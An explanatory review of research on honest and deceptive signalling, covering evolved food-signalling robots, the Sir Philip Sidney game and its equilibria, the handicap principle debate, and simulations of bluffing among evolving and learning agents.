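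With the charge, the frequency of signalling became a better guide to whether signals were helpful. It rose with relatedness (0.48), and in the three most related treatments it was associated with better foraging. In the other two, more frequent signalling was still associated with worse foraging, so frequency can't show whether a population's signals were helpful unless relatedness is also known.

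The reliability index had a significantly higher correlation with the score than plain frequency did in only three conditions: when light was free and relatedness was 0.54 or 0.75, and when light was costly and the robots were unrelated. Frequency is most misleading where signals cost little, and Mitri and colleagues note that studies of animals have found some signals of this kind.

### Honest robots among strangers

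All these robots evolved with the same kind of companions throughout. In 2012, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller examined what happens when robots with honest signals meet robots from other populations, in *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*. They bred 20 populations for 1,000 generations, in groups of 20 clones. There was no poison, the robots could detect food only while standing on it, and each could light up in blue or green.

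In every population, the robots came to show one colour at the food. In 11 populations they used no other signal. In the other 9 they also showed the second colour while away from the food, which in effect signalled that there was no food there. The populations diverged within the first ten generations, depending on which habit happened to spread first. When Wischmann and colleagues blocked the second colour, scores fell in the two-signal populations but did not change significantly in the others.

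The simpler system worked better among robots from the same population. Robots in one-signal populations spent 19.6% of their time on the food, compared with 16.8% in two-signal populations. Wischmann and colleagues then put ten robots from one population in an arena with ten from another, in every possible pairing, for a total of 760,000 contests. The food had room for at most 14 robots. The two-signal populations now did better. Their time on the food fell by 16.1%, to 14%, while that of the one-signal populations fell by 43.6%, to 11.1%.

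Wischmann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and robustness to competition. It could arise because the populations had settled on their colours independently, so one population's colour for "no food" could be another's colour for "food". Robots of the second population would then have followed their rivals' lights to empty parts of the arena.

Even if this did happen, it would not be functional deception. The lights would have misled the rivals and benefited their senders, but selection had not preserved the lights for that reason, because the populations first met after they had stopped evolving. If Wischmann and colleagues had continued selection during the contests, they could have seen whether robots evolved to exploit each other's codes or to hide their own.

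### Later robots, and whether anyone has repeated the result

More recent experiments have mostly given robots a common interest, which removes the reason to hide anything. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, a 2023 study that also involved Floreano and Keller, a sender could detect food at one of five sites on a circular track, while a receiver could not. The two could communicate only in a shared nest, and the program scored them as a pair on how long the receiver spent at the site with food.

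Senders could vary the strength of their signal, but none of the 40 populations used strength to indicate the food's location. Most relied on when the signal began, and about half on how long it lasted. Both depended on how long the sender took to travel from the food. In all 40 populations, the signal's start time came to vary with the food's location, and within a few generations of that change, receivers began to outperform those without communication.

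When the experimenters forced senders to move at a fixed speed, which removed the timing information, signal strength did evolve as a code. It scored higher than timing (0.51 against 0.47) but took on average 42 times as many generations to appear.

Another recent experiment shows how easily one could mistake an innocent pattern for concealment. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, pairs of small simulated robots with identical genomes searched for a patch of food that they could detect only by driving onto it, and the program scored them as a team. Each could send a one-bit signal whose direction the other could sense. Three runs from different random starts reached almost the same score in different ways:

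| Run | Signals on the food | Signals off the food | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.3% of steps | 1.3% of steps | 0.588 |
| 2 | Never | Never | 0.574 |
| 3 | 82.5% of steps | 99.8% of steps | 0.600 |

The robots in the third run signalled almost constantly when away from the food and less often when on it. The unrelated robots of 2007 looked deceptive because they showed the same pattern, but here the signal helped both partners. When the experimenter scrambled the signal's apparent direction, the score dropped from 0.600 to 0.203, so each robot was evidently steering by the other's signal. Where a robot signals is therefore not enough evidence that it is misleading others.

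Silence is not conclusive evidence of concealment either. In a further run, robots with a compass that pointed to the food stopped signalling altogether by generation 90, although they had nothing to gain from secrecy. A signal can disappear because no one needs it. In the Lausanne experiments, a comparison with robots whose signals had no consequences shows that the silence was suppression. Those robots' light stayed more informative than that of unrelated robots that could see one another.

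The intended purpose of a signal can also be misleading. In *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) gave two robots a signal meant to bring the second to the food once the first had arrived. It mainly helped a stuck robot start moving again. Switching it off made no detectable difference to how often either robot reached the food. One succeeded in 49.8% of trials with the signal and 49.0% without it, and the other in 71.2% with it and 73.4% without it.

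In *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, a review of robot swarms that learn while they work, Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025) warn that even a slight mismatch between what benefits a robot and what benefits its swarm can make communication worse. This could happen without anyone intending it, because in many such swarms each robot rates its own performance and passes its control settings on to its neighbours. Settings that earn a high rating can therefore spread whether or not they help the group.

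For evidence about signalling, though, the review relies on the 2007 experiment and on Wischmann and colleagues, whom it cites for the idea that robots develop less efficient communication to gain an advantage over competitors. In their experiment, the less efficient system did prove advantageous, but it had evolved before there were any competitors.

No research group other than the original one in Lausanne appears to have repeated the finding that competing robots evolve to hide food. The Lausanne researchers reproduced it in new populations in 2009 and again in 2011 with groups of unrelated robots, the second time using a different group size. But they used nearly the same robots, arena and controller throughout, so any quirk of that design would affect every version of the result.

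Some outside evidence fits the explanation. *Conditions Enabling the Evolution* simulated agents in an artificial world and found that food signals were most likely to evolve when food was hard to find but plentiful at each site. Under those conditions, information about food is valuable and agents lose little by sharing it. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* lists several other studies of deceptive communication in simulated ecosystems, but these studies use different kinds of agents and do not test the same result.

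A replication would not be difficult, because the code for the small robots with the one-bit signal is public. Their patch of food is currently large enough for both partners. An experimenter could give the two robots different genomes, score each on its own feeding time, and shrink the patch until only one robot fits.

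## When lying pays in a simple signalling game

The robots that hid food were under several pressures: crowding, relatedness and, in some runs, a penalty for lighting up. In 1991 John Maynard Smith had included similar pressures in a much simpler model, the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which one individual can ask another for something it may not need. Six numbers define the game, and they are enough to calculate when honest signals are stable, when a mixture of true and false signals is stable, and when nobody signals. "Stable" here means a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. These calculations don't show whether evolving populations reach an equilibrium, which researchers have studied with simulations.

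### The game

The game takes its name from the Elizabethan poet and soldier who, according to legend, lay dying on a battlefield and passed his water to another wounded man. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, describe it as an exchange between a child (the sender) and a parent (the donor):

1. Chance makes the sender needy, with probability m, or healthy. Only the sender knows which.
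2. The sender either signals, at a cost c, or stays silent for free.
3. The donor, having seen the signal or the silence, gives up a resource or keeps it.

A sender that gets the resource has a fitness of 1. Without it, a needy sender has a fitness of 1 − a and a healthy one 1 − b, where a is larger than b. The donor has a fitness of 1 if it keeps the resource and 1 − d if it gives it away. Because the two are relatives, each also adds k times the other's fitness to its own, where k is their relatedness.

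*Maynard Smith revisited* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2025) sets out Maynard Smith's own version, in which a thirsty sender that gets no water always dies, so a = 1, and signalling multiplies the sender's chance of survival by 1 − c instead of subtracting c from it. The condition for honesty is the same.

In one example, a = 1, b = 0.2, d = 0.3, k = 0.5 and m = 0.25. A quarter of senders are needy, and they die without the resource. The others lose a fifth of their fitness without it.

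### When honesty is stable

Giving to a needy sender costs the donor d and brings it ka through its relative. The donor should therefore give to a needy sender if ka is at least d, and refuse a healthy one if kb is at most d. Together,

a ≥ d/k ≥ b

This is Hamilton's rule, with relatedness now written as k, the benefit as a or b, and the cost as d. In the example, d/k is 0.6, so the donor would like to help only needy senders.

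Now suppose that donors give whenever they see a signal. A needy sender that signals gains a, pays c, and loses kd because its relative is worse off. It should signal if a ≥ c + kd. A healthy sender gains only b from the resource and should stay silent if c + kd ≥ b. Honest signalling is stable when both are true:

a ≥ c + kd ≥ b

In the example, kd is 0.15. Before subtracting the signal's cost, a needy sender gains 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 by getting the resource, and a healthy one gains 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05. Full honesty therefore requires a signal cost between 0.05 and 0.85.

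The cost needed to keep signals honest depends on the relatedness, k, between sender and donor. If k is below 0.3, the donor won't give even to a needy sender. If k is above two thirds, a healthy sender doesn't want the resource, because its relative's loss outweighs its own gain, and honest signals need no cost. Between these values, sender and donor disagree about whether a healthy sender should get the resource, and the minimum cost of an honest signal falls from 0.11 to zero as k rises.

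### The handicap principle

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that elaborate displays such as the peacock's tail are reliable because they burden the animals that carry them. If such displays were no burden, any male could grow one, and females would stop responding to them. Zahavi later presented this as a general law, the handicap principle, which holds that every honest signal must burden the signaller. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019), a critical history of the idea, traces its wide acceptance to 1990, when the biologist Alan Grafen published models that appeared to vindicate it. The Sidney game became a standard illustration of the principle.

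When b is greater than kd, a healthy sender would gain by asking for the resource, so a free signal can't stay honest. A signal cost of at least b − kd removes that gain, while needy senders still benefit from signalling.

Both kinds of sender face the same cost in this game, but they behave differently because the resource is worth more to one of them. Peacocks, by contrast, are thought to differ in how costly the tail is to them. *Honest signalling made simple*, by Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, calls the first mechanism "differential benefits" and the second "differential costs", and uses "handicap" only for the second.

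### When the signal is too cheap

Suppose a sender loses only 0.02 by signalling. If donors answer every signal, a healthy sender gains 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 by lying, so honesty is no longer stable, though communication can still survive in part.

Kane and Zollman explain this with a cycle like the one in matching pennies, a children's game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If only needy senders signal, donors do best to answer. If donors answer, healthy senders do best to signal too. If everyone signals, donors do best to stop giving. If donors stop giving, healthy senders do best to save the cost of signalling, and the signals that remain are honest again. Games with a cycle of this kind have an equilibrium in which both sides mix their strategies. In the Sidney game it is called the hybrid equilibrium, and it requires three things:

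- The donor wants to help needy senders only: a ≥ d/k ≥ b, or 1 ≥ 0.6 ≥ 0.2.
- The signal is too cheap for full honesty: b > c + kd, or 0.2 > 0.17.
- A donor that knows nothing about the sender would keep the resource: d > k(ma + (1 − m)b), or 0.3 > 0.2.

Each side has to mix in proportions that leave the other with no better option. Let y be the share of signals that donors answer. A healthy sender is indifferent between lying and staying silent when its expected gain equals the cost of the signal:

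y(b − kd) = c, so y = 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4

Donors therefore answer 40% of signals. Signalling gains needy senders 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34 on average and loses them 0.02, so they always signal.

Let t be the share of signals that are true. A donor is indifferent between giving and keeping when the expected benefit to its relative, weighted by relatedness, equals its own loss:

k(ta + (1 − t)b) = d, so t = (d/k − b) / (a − b) = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5

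Half of all signals must be true. Since a quarter of senders are needy (m = 0.25) and all of them signal, another quarter must be healthy senders that lie. If x is the share of healthy senders that lie, then (1 − m)x = 0.25, so x = 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. Donors still refuse silent senders, who are all healthy.

In 1,200 encounters, the 300 needy senders signal truthfully and 300 of the 900 healthy ones signal falsely. Donors respond to 240 of the 600 signals with a gift, and on average half of those gifts go to healthy senders. The false signals are functional deception because donors sometimes respond as though a healthy sender were needy, and healthy senders gain enough from those responses to make lying worthwhile.

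The cost c does not appear in the donor's indifference condition. Below the threshold of 0.05, a more expensive signal therefore doesn't make senders any more honest at equilibrium. It makes donors more willing to answer:

| Signal cost c | Healthy senders that lie | Signals that donors answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One third | 20% |
| 0.02 | One third | 40% |
| 0.04 | One third | 80% |
| 0.10 (honest equilibrium) | None | 100% |

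The amount of lying depends on how common need is. If only 10% of senders were needy, one in nine healthy senders could lie before donors stopped giving.

Only needy senders benefit from this partial communication. Healthy senders do no better than if they stayed silent, and donors do no better than if they ignored every signal. In the earlier food-call example, hearers stopped responding when fewer than 40% of calls were true. In the hybrid equilibrium, the share of true signals is exactly at that kind of threshold.

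It is also less stable than honesty. Huttegger and Zollman point out in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory* that it is not an evolutionarily stable strategy, Maynard Smith's term for a strategy that selection protects against any rare mutant. A healthy sender does equally well by lying or staying silent, so selection doesn't immediately remove a few extra liars.

Elliott Wagner's *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* reports the same kind of partly informative mixture outside biology, in the economist Michael Spence's model of education, where workers use schooling to signal their ability to employers.

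### Silence and a minority of cheats

The game also has pooling equilibria, in which every sender stays silent and the donor learns nothing. In the example, a donor with no information keeps the resource, and a needy sender gains nothing by signalling to donors that ignore signals. If more than half of senders were needy, an uninformed donor would give to everyone, and no one would have a reason to signal. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that Maynard Smith's original analysis overlooked this second outcome, and that some later work deliberately excluded it.

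Silence is only weakly stable. Donors never see a signal, so selection doesn't act on how they would respond to one, and by chance some might come to answer signals. A needy sender gains by signalling once the share of such donors exceeds c / (a − kd). That threshold is about 2.4% if the signal costs 0.02 and 59% if it costs 0.5, so a cost high enough to keep signals honest also makes it harder for signalling to replace silence.

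Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann showed in 1997 that honest signalling can even leave both sides worse off than silence. If 60% of senders are needy and an honest signal costs 0.3, the average sender's fitness, counting relatives, is 1.15 with honest signals and 1.35 if donors give to everyone without being asked. The donor's is 1.19 with honest signals and 1.20 without. This result depends on the numbers, though Quanta Magazine (2013) reported it as though it held whenever honesty was stable. If 25% of senders are needy and a signal costs 0.05, both sides do better with honest signals than with silence (1.30 against 1.10 for senders, and 1.34 against 1.30 for donors).

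Other equilibria lie between honesty and silence. If there are more than two levels of need, senders at neighbouring levels may all use the same signal, which biologists call partial pooling. This makes the signal vague, but no sender imitates another that behaves differently. Kane and Zollman consider the hybrid equilibrium closer to the "cheating" equilibria in models of animal contests, where some individuals signal honestly and others of the same kind do not.

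Johnstone and Grafen (1993), in *Dishonesty and the handicap principle*, argued that the handicap principle allows some dishonesty and that perfect honesty will almost never occur. The principle requires signals to be honest only on average, so if signallers use several different strategies at equilibrium, some can be dishonest.

The Sidney game can illustrate the point if signalling harms some senders less than others. Suppose a signal reduces fitness by 0.10 for most senders but by only 0.02 for one healthy sender in ten. These few gain 0.03 by lying, while the other healthy senders would lose 0.05. About 77% of signals are then true, well above the 50% needed for donors to benefit from responding, so donors answer all of them. They continue to do so until a third of healthy senders have the smaller fitness loss. Unlike the liars in the hybrid equilibrium, these liars are strictly better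 off lying, and the other healthy senders are strictly better off staying silent.

### Whether honest signals have to be costly

At the honest equilibrium only needy senders signal, so only they pay. But their payments aren't what keeps healthy senders quiet. Healthy senders are quiet because of what a false signal would cost *them*. The Sidney game hides this difference by charging everyone the same c. With separate charges, honesty requires a true signal to cost at most a − kd (0.85 in the example) and a false one to cost at least b − kd (0.05):

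| Cost of a true signal | Cost of a false signal | Is honesty stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.10 | Yes, and honest signals are free |
| −0.05 (a benefit) | 0.10 | Yes, and honest senders profit from the signal itself |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | No, healthy senders gain by lying |

The last row shows that a costly signal can still be dishonest. Higham (2014), in *How does honest costly signaling work?*, argued that the costs honest signallers actually incur are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty.

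In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) made the argument about signals that vary in strength. In their simplest model, a sender can advertise any quality up to its true one without penalty, but dies if it advertises more. Every sender then advertises its true quality and incurs no penalty. They showed that smooth cost curves can have nearly the same effect if they bend sharply enough at the honest signal.

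Lachmann and colleagues give the example of the male sparrow's black bib, which indicates fighting ability and takes almost no resources to grow. Other sparrows can test the claim by starting a fight, and they attack birds whose bibs exaggerate. A peahen can't test a peacock's genes before she mates, so the cost of growing the tail has to deter exaggeration. The group therefore expected low-cost signals where receivers can check the claim or where interests coincide, and costly signals elsewhere.

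They also accepted that some honest signals must be costly. If begging mainly costs a chick by attracting predators, it may be equally dangerous for hungry and well-fed chicks, as in the original Sidney game. A cost high enough to deter well-fed chicks then falls on hungry ones too. *One problem, too many solutions* (Számadó, Czégel and Zachar, 2019) showed that the standard prediction of a single, necessary cost of begging depends on the assumption that the cost is the same for both. If the cost can vary with the chick's condition, many different cost functions make begging honest.

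A more general proof followed in Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. In their model, a donor can share any portion z of a resource, and ẑ is the portion that suits the donor for a sender of a given quality. The sender's fitness combines the benefit B of receiving z with the effect of the signal used to ask for it. For honesty to be stable, the total near ẑ must have the form

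sender's fitness = B(ẑ) + D − ε(z − ẑ)² + …

where ε is positive. The last term makes asking for more or less than ẑ a mistake. D is the effect of signalling on an honest sender, and it raises or lowers the whole curve without moving its peak. It can be negative (a cost), zero or positive (a benefit), and honesty is equally stable in each case.

Some critics want to discard the handicap principle altogether. Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen's 1990 model never supported it. Zahavi claimed that signals are honest because they are wasteful, whereas in Grafen's model males invest efficiently, and weaker males signal less because the costs of signalling more would outweigh the benefits for them. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2023), in *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals*, use the same reasoning to predict that deception should appear when senders of different quality face the same trade-off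 between a signal's costs and benefits. For example, nothing prevents an edible butterfly from growing the wing pattern of a toxic one if both face the same trade-off. *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds the example of animals near death, which have little future to protect and so lose less by exaggerating than others would.

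### The defence of costly signalling

Grafen has since accepted that honest signals need not do the signaller much harm, but he does not accept that this defeats the theory. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) starts with a trait that varies with quality before it becomes a signal. For example, the best tail length for flight may be greater for high-quality males. Females come to prefer longer tails, and males can then gain by growing tails longer than is best for flight.

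The outcome depends on β, the rate at which the best tail length for flight rises with quality. If β is high, a poor male would have to grow a tail far too long for his own flight to pass as a good one, so good males hardly need to exaggerate. If β is low, imitation does less harm to a poor male's flight, and good males have to grow much longer tails to stand out. With the other quantities in the model set to 1, the exaggeration levels off at 1/β. When β is 2, a high-quality male's tail is half a unit over his best length, and he loses about 12% of the fitness that depends on flight. When β is 0.5, it is two units over, and he loses about 86%. In both cases, a female can infer a male's quality exactly from the length of his tail.

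Biernaskie and colleagues suggest that the barn swallow's modest tail evolved from a strong cue of this kind and the peacock's from a weak one. They see cues that take little to produce and extravagant handicaps as two ends of one continuum. Signals all along it are honest because a false one would do the signaller more harm than good, in their view.

This agrees with the critics on the central point. Chisausky and colleagues, including Bergstrom, who co-wrote the 2001 objection, also conclude that low-cost honest signals refute the handicap principle as a universal law but leave the handicap hypothesis logically sound as an account of particular signals. Part of the remaining disagreement is about words. For instance, Fraser (2011), in *Costly signalling theories*, counts signals that punishment keeps honest as costly signals, even if honest senders are never punished.

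The remaining question is how often real signals burden the signaller, and the evidence is mixed. Számadó, Zachar and Penn cite studies in which the peacock's tail improved flight performance instead of harming it. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite an experiment with blue jays in which honesty persisted when the burden of signalling was large and disappeared when it was small. But if the larger burden applied to true and false signals alike, as in the Sidney game, that result fits both accounts.

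Separating the effect of the cost of honest signals from that of the incentive to lie requires an experiment that varies the two independently. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) did this with human players in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*. Honesty appeared whenever high- and low-quality senders faced suitably different trade-offs, whether honest signals were costly, free or profitable, so the cost of honest signals could not explain it.

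## What simulated populations evolve: honesty, bluffing or silence

Researchers have started populations from random, silent or honest behaviour and let selection or learning run to see which of the Sidney game's equilibria they reach. Most did not end up honest, and what they did instead depended largely on what a receiver would do without a signal.

### Signals that serve both sides

In 1984 Krebs and Dawkins predicted that a conflict of interest would start an arms race, with senders exaggerating, receivers growing sceptical and signals becoming ever more costly. Where interests coincide, they expected cheap signals, which they called "conspiratorial whispers". Noble designed a game to test both predictions. A hidden state is high or low with equal probability, and only the sender knows which. The high state might mean that the sender has found food. The sender can signal at a cost C<sub>S</sub>,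 and the receiver can respond at a cost C<sub>R</sub>. A response in the high state changes the sender's fitness by P<sub>S</sub> and the receiver's by P<sub>R</sub>, which gives four quadrants:

| Quadrant | Effect on sender | Effect on receiver | Did lasting signals evolve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutualism | Gain | Gain | Yes, in part of the quadrant |
| Altruism | Loss | Gain | No |
| Selfishness | Gain | Loss | No |
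| Spite | Loss | Loss | No |

In theory, honest signalling is stable only if the signaller's payoff (P<sub>S</sub>) exceeds its cost (C<sub>S</sub>) and the receiver's payoff (P<sub>R</sub>) exceeds its cost (C<sub>R</sub>). Noble then simulated 100 agents for 500 generations at every whole-number value of P<sub>S</sub> and P<sub>R</sub> from −5 to 5, with both costs set to 1. For each combination, 25 runs started with an honest population and 25 with a silent one. Communication survived or emerged only where both signaller and receiver gained.

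Even there, silent populations sometimes stayed silent. Since the state is high half the time, a receiver that responds to everything earns P<sub>R</sub>/2 − 1 per game, which is positive when P<sub>R</sub> is above 2. Receivers then respond no matter what they hear, so senders have no reason to give up fitness for a signal. Noble calls this "blind optimism", and it persists even though communication would raise the population's average fitness.

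A second simulation let the strength and cost of the signal vary continuously, along with the strength a receiver demanded before it responded. This made an arms race possible, but none appeared. With P<sub>S</sub> at 5 and P<sub>R</sub> at 0, communication evolved but didn't last. The costliest signals evolved where senders gained a lot and receivers barely gained, and signals became less costly as the receiver's gain rose. Krebs and Dawkins expected this pattern, but here it appeared within the region of common interest. Noble concludes that the results neither support nor contradict their prediction about conflict, because no stable signalling evolved under conflict.

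Two changes to the model did let senders exploit receivers. In one, receivers earned a bonus for responding to weak signals, as they might if the same senses helped them find food. In the other, the receivers' thresholds mutated at a tenth of the normal rate. In both cases, receivers responded to signals even though doing so harmed them, and the signals were most costly. The receivers that earned the bonus were like the robots that kept approaching blue light because it still tended to lead them to food.

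Noble's main game gives senders no reason to lie, because the receiver's response doesn't affect their fitness in the low state. When Noble changed the game so that senders gained from any response, communication almost disappeared. It largely returned when signalling in the low state reduced the sender's fitness five times as much as signalling in the high state.

### Giving without being asked

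In the Sidney game, blind optimism means that nobody signals and donors give to everyone. This outcome appeared in a test of Johnstone and Grafen's argument that signals need to be honest only on average. In their version of the game, most senders signal only when thirsty, a less closely related minority always signals, and donors give to anyone who signals.

Hamblin (2007), in *Exploring the dynamics of biological game theory models with genetic algorithms*, found that the partly dishonest strategies were not an equilibrium with the numbers originally published, and lowered the minority's signal cost from 0.3 to 0.1 to make them one. Hamblin then ran an evolutionary algorithm 21,000 times, with 100 strategies evolving for 500 generations in each run, and varied the mutation rate and the share of initial strategies that already followed this equilibrium. Populations that started at random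 almost never reached it and instead settled on never signalling and always giving. The partly dishonest equilibrium reliably took over only if mutation was rare and at least 40 to 45% of the population followed it from the start. Hamblin and Hurd (2009), in *When will evolution lead to deceptive signaling*, published the same conclusion.

Everyone also had higher fitness with silence than with partly dishonest signals: 1.27 versus 1.20 for donors, 1.40 versus 1.12 for the majority of senders, and 1.16 versus 1.06 for the minority.

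The choice of numbers explains much of this. Hamblin's payoffs imply that 60% of senders are thirsty and that the average relatedness is 0.47. A thirsty sender gains 1 from the water and any other sender gains 0.2, so the average sender gains 0.68. Because the donor is related to the sender, this is worth 0.47 × 0.68 = 0.32 to the donor. The donor loses only 0.2 by giving, so it has little need to know who is thirsty.

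Hamblin also drew a million random sets of parameter values for which the partly dishonest equilibrium exists, and every set also had a silent equilibrium. Donors in the silent equilibrium always gave in 91% of the sets and never gave in the rest. But the evolutionary runs used only the original example, so they don't show how often populations would evolve silence in the other sets.

### Cheap signals and partial honesty

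If a donor would keep the resource unless it knew that the sender was needy, a silent sender gets nothing, and signals have more to offer. Kane and Zollman compared how easily honest and hybrid equilibria evolve in such games. They drew 1,000 random games that had an honest equilibrium and 1,000 that had a hybrid one, and started each game from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies. The mixtures changed by the replicator equation, a standard model of selection:

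change in a strategy's share = share × (its fitness − average fitness)

If 10% of senders lie and their fitness is 0.03 above average, liars make up 10.3% of senders a generation later.

In almost half of the games with an honest equilibrium, hardly any starting mixtures of strategies led to it. The honest equilibrium evolved more often when the signal's cost was only slightly above the minimum needed for honesty. In games with a hybrid equilibrium, populations were much more likely to reach that equilibrium than populations in the honest games were to reach the honest one. This comparison is not quite fair, because donors in all the hybrid games would keep the resource if uninformed, while the honest games could include some in which donors would give to everyone.

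In their second experiment, Kane and Zollman gave senders two signals, one costly enough to support full honesty and one not, so that the honest and hybrid equilibria both existed in the same game. The hybrid equilibrium was the more likely outcome in the vast majority of 1,000 random games. A low-cost signal has an advantage at the start because a needy sender gains by using it even if few donors respond. Honesty did better only when both signals had very low costs. As the cost of a signal approaches zero, donors at the hybrid equilibrium respond to almost no signals, and the population is hard to distinguish from one that has stopped communicating.

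A population close to the hybrid equilibrium may also keep circling it without settling, as the rates of lying and giving go up and down in turn. Kane and Zollman's model leaves out mutation and chance. In a similar game, Huttegger and Zollman found that mutation made the hybrid equilibrium more important.

### Learners that bluffed more than the theory predicts

Learning can produce a similar mixture. Catteeuw and Manderick (2016), in *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals*, had 100 agents play the Sidney game using Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the reward from each action. After each game, the agent moved the estimate for the action it had taken a tenth of the way toward the fitness, u, that it had just received:

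new Q = Q + 0.1 × (u − Q)

Agents took the action with the highest estimate 99% of the time and otherwise chose at random. Each played about 10,000 games as sender and 10,000 as receiver.

Half of the senders were needy and would die without the resource. Healthy senders had a 0.8 chance of surviving without it, as did receivers that gave it away. Signalling multiplied the sender's chance of survival by 0.9, and the relatedness between sender and receiver was 0.25. Needy senders learned to signal almost every time, and healthy senders bluffed about half the time. Receivers gave away the resource in response to about 90% of signals and kept it when the sender was silent.

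Catteeuw and Manderick describe this as similar to the hybrid equilibrium, but the proportions are very different. With these payoffs, only 16% of healthy senders would bluff at the hybrid equilibrium, and receivers would give in response to 62% of signals. The receivers in the simulation gave too often. Giving to a signaller always brought them 1.025 (0.8 + 0.25 × 0.9), while refusing brought 1 if the sender was needy and 1.18 if it was healthy. Since a third of the signals were false, refusing would have brought an average of 1.06.

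The way the receivers learned probably explains why they didn't discover that refusing had become the better choice. If most of a receiver's recent refusals happened to involve needy senders, its estimate of the value of refusing would fall below 1.025. It would then give every time, except for the one signal in 200 that it refused at random, so it would have few chances to correct the estimate. Deception among learning agents can therefore exceed what an equilibrium allows, and last for a long time, because receivers seldom try refusing.

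Catteeuw and Manderick also varied the signal cost and relatedness. Honest signalling emerged only when relatedness was low and the signal cost moderate, which is a small part of the range in which it is stable. In most of the rest of that range, senders stayed silent and receivers gave to everyone. This fits the payoffs, because a receiver that knows nothing about the sender does best by giving when relatedness exceeds one third.

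When relatedness was below that level and signal costs were low, a stronger conflict of interest could reduce lying. At a signal cost of 0.05, healthy senders bluffed most when relatedness was about 0.3, and less as it fell toward 0.2. Less closely related receivers have less to gain from helping, so they tolerate fewer false signals. Below a relatedness of about 0.2, receivers refused everyone and signalling stopped. Half of the encounters still looked honest, because a healthy sender stayed silent and the receiver kept the resource, but the agents did the same when the sender was needy.

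### Learners with nothing to reveal

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi ran another Q-learning experiment and drew the stronger conclusion that the Sidney game gives no incentive for honest signalling. They had pairs of agents play 500 rounds, the first 50 at random, and repeated this 1,000 times for each of three sets of parameter values. The sender could stay silent, signal weakly at a cost of 0.25 or signal strongly at a cost of 0.75. The table shows the results for the learning settings that worked best, with a gift's cost to the donor and its value to the donor through its relative.

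| Cost of giving | Worth of giving to a needy sender | Worth of giving to a healthy sender | Runs in which the sender never signalled | Donor's most common strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 83.3% | Always keep (97.1% of runs) |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 46.1% | Always give (94.6%) |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 82.4% | Always give (48.2%) |

Donors did usually learn to give without a signal in the second case, and this was also their most common strategy in the third. But the sender was needy in every round of some runs and in no round of the others, so donors could learn from their rewards alone whether to give, and a signal would have added no information.

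Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi chose these two extremes to check robustness, because Maynard Smith had shown that the probability of need doesn't affect whether honesty is stable. But he assumed that the sender is sometimes needy and sometimes healthy. If it is always one or the other, the donor has nothing to learn from a signal.

Making need unpredictable would not have been enough to fix this. The table shows that giving leaves the donor worse off in the first case and better off in the other two, whether the sender is needy or healthy. Signals are useful only if the donor does best by helping the needy and not the healthy, so none of the three cases meets the condition. The learning rule they describe also based each agent's choice on what both agents had done in the previous round, so a signal could influence a gift only in the next round.

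Their mathematical argument has a related weakness, because they compare the sender's payoff with and without a signal while holding the donor's action fixed. Signals work by changing what the donor does, so any costly signal looks pointless in that comparison. Catteeuw and Manderick's experiment is better evidence that learners can settle on silent giving, since half of their senders were needy and receivers had to act without knowing which ones.

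### Punishing liars

In the Sir Philip Sidney game, a liar risks only the cost of its signal, unless liars are punished when caught. According to *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (2019), earlier research on the game found that punishment can promote honesty when the conflict of interest is moderate and signals have little or no cost.

Clark and Kimbrough (2017), in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, studied punishment that benefits the punisher. Their model was inspired by paper wasps, whose facial markings indicate how aggressive they are, and has 3,000 agents in three castes of different strength. An agent can bluff by signalling that it is stronger than it is, or lure weaker opponents into a fight by signalling that it is weaker. The stronger agent wins any fight and takes a share of the loser's resources, with a larger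 share if the loser signalled falsely. For example, a winner from the middle caste takes half of an honest loser's resources and three quarters of a liar's. When an agent runs out of resources, a new one replaces it and copies the signalling strategy of the richer of two randomly chosen members of its caste.

At the start, 85% of agents were liars. After two million encounters under the harshest punishment, lying had disappeared from the middle caste and almost disappeared from the other two. When Clark and Kimbrough halved the model's main settings, including the penalties, lying again died out in the middle caste, but about a third of the strongest agents remained liars. They suggest that honest and deceptive signals can coexist stably under moderate punishment. But lying among the strongest agents was still declining, so the mixture may have been temporary.

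With every setting at a tenth of its original value, the strongest caste didn't change. This is weak evidence about whether lying was advantageous, because on average only one member of the caste died per run, compared with about 10,000 under the harshest settings, so selection was very weak. In all versions, agents decided whether to fight by a fixed rule and could not evolve to ignore signals. The model therefore tests whether punishment removes liars, but not whether receivers would keep responding to their signals.

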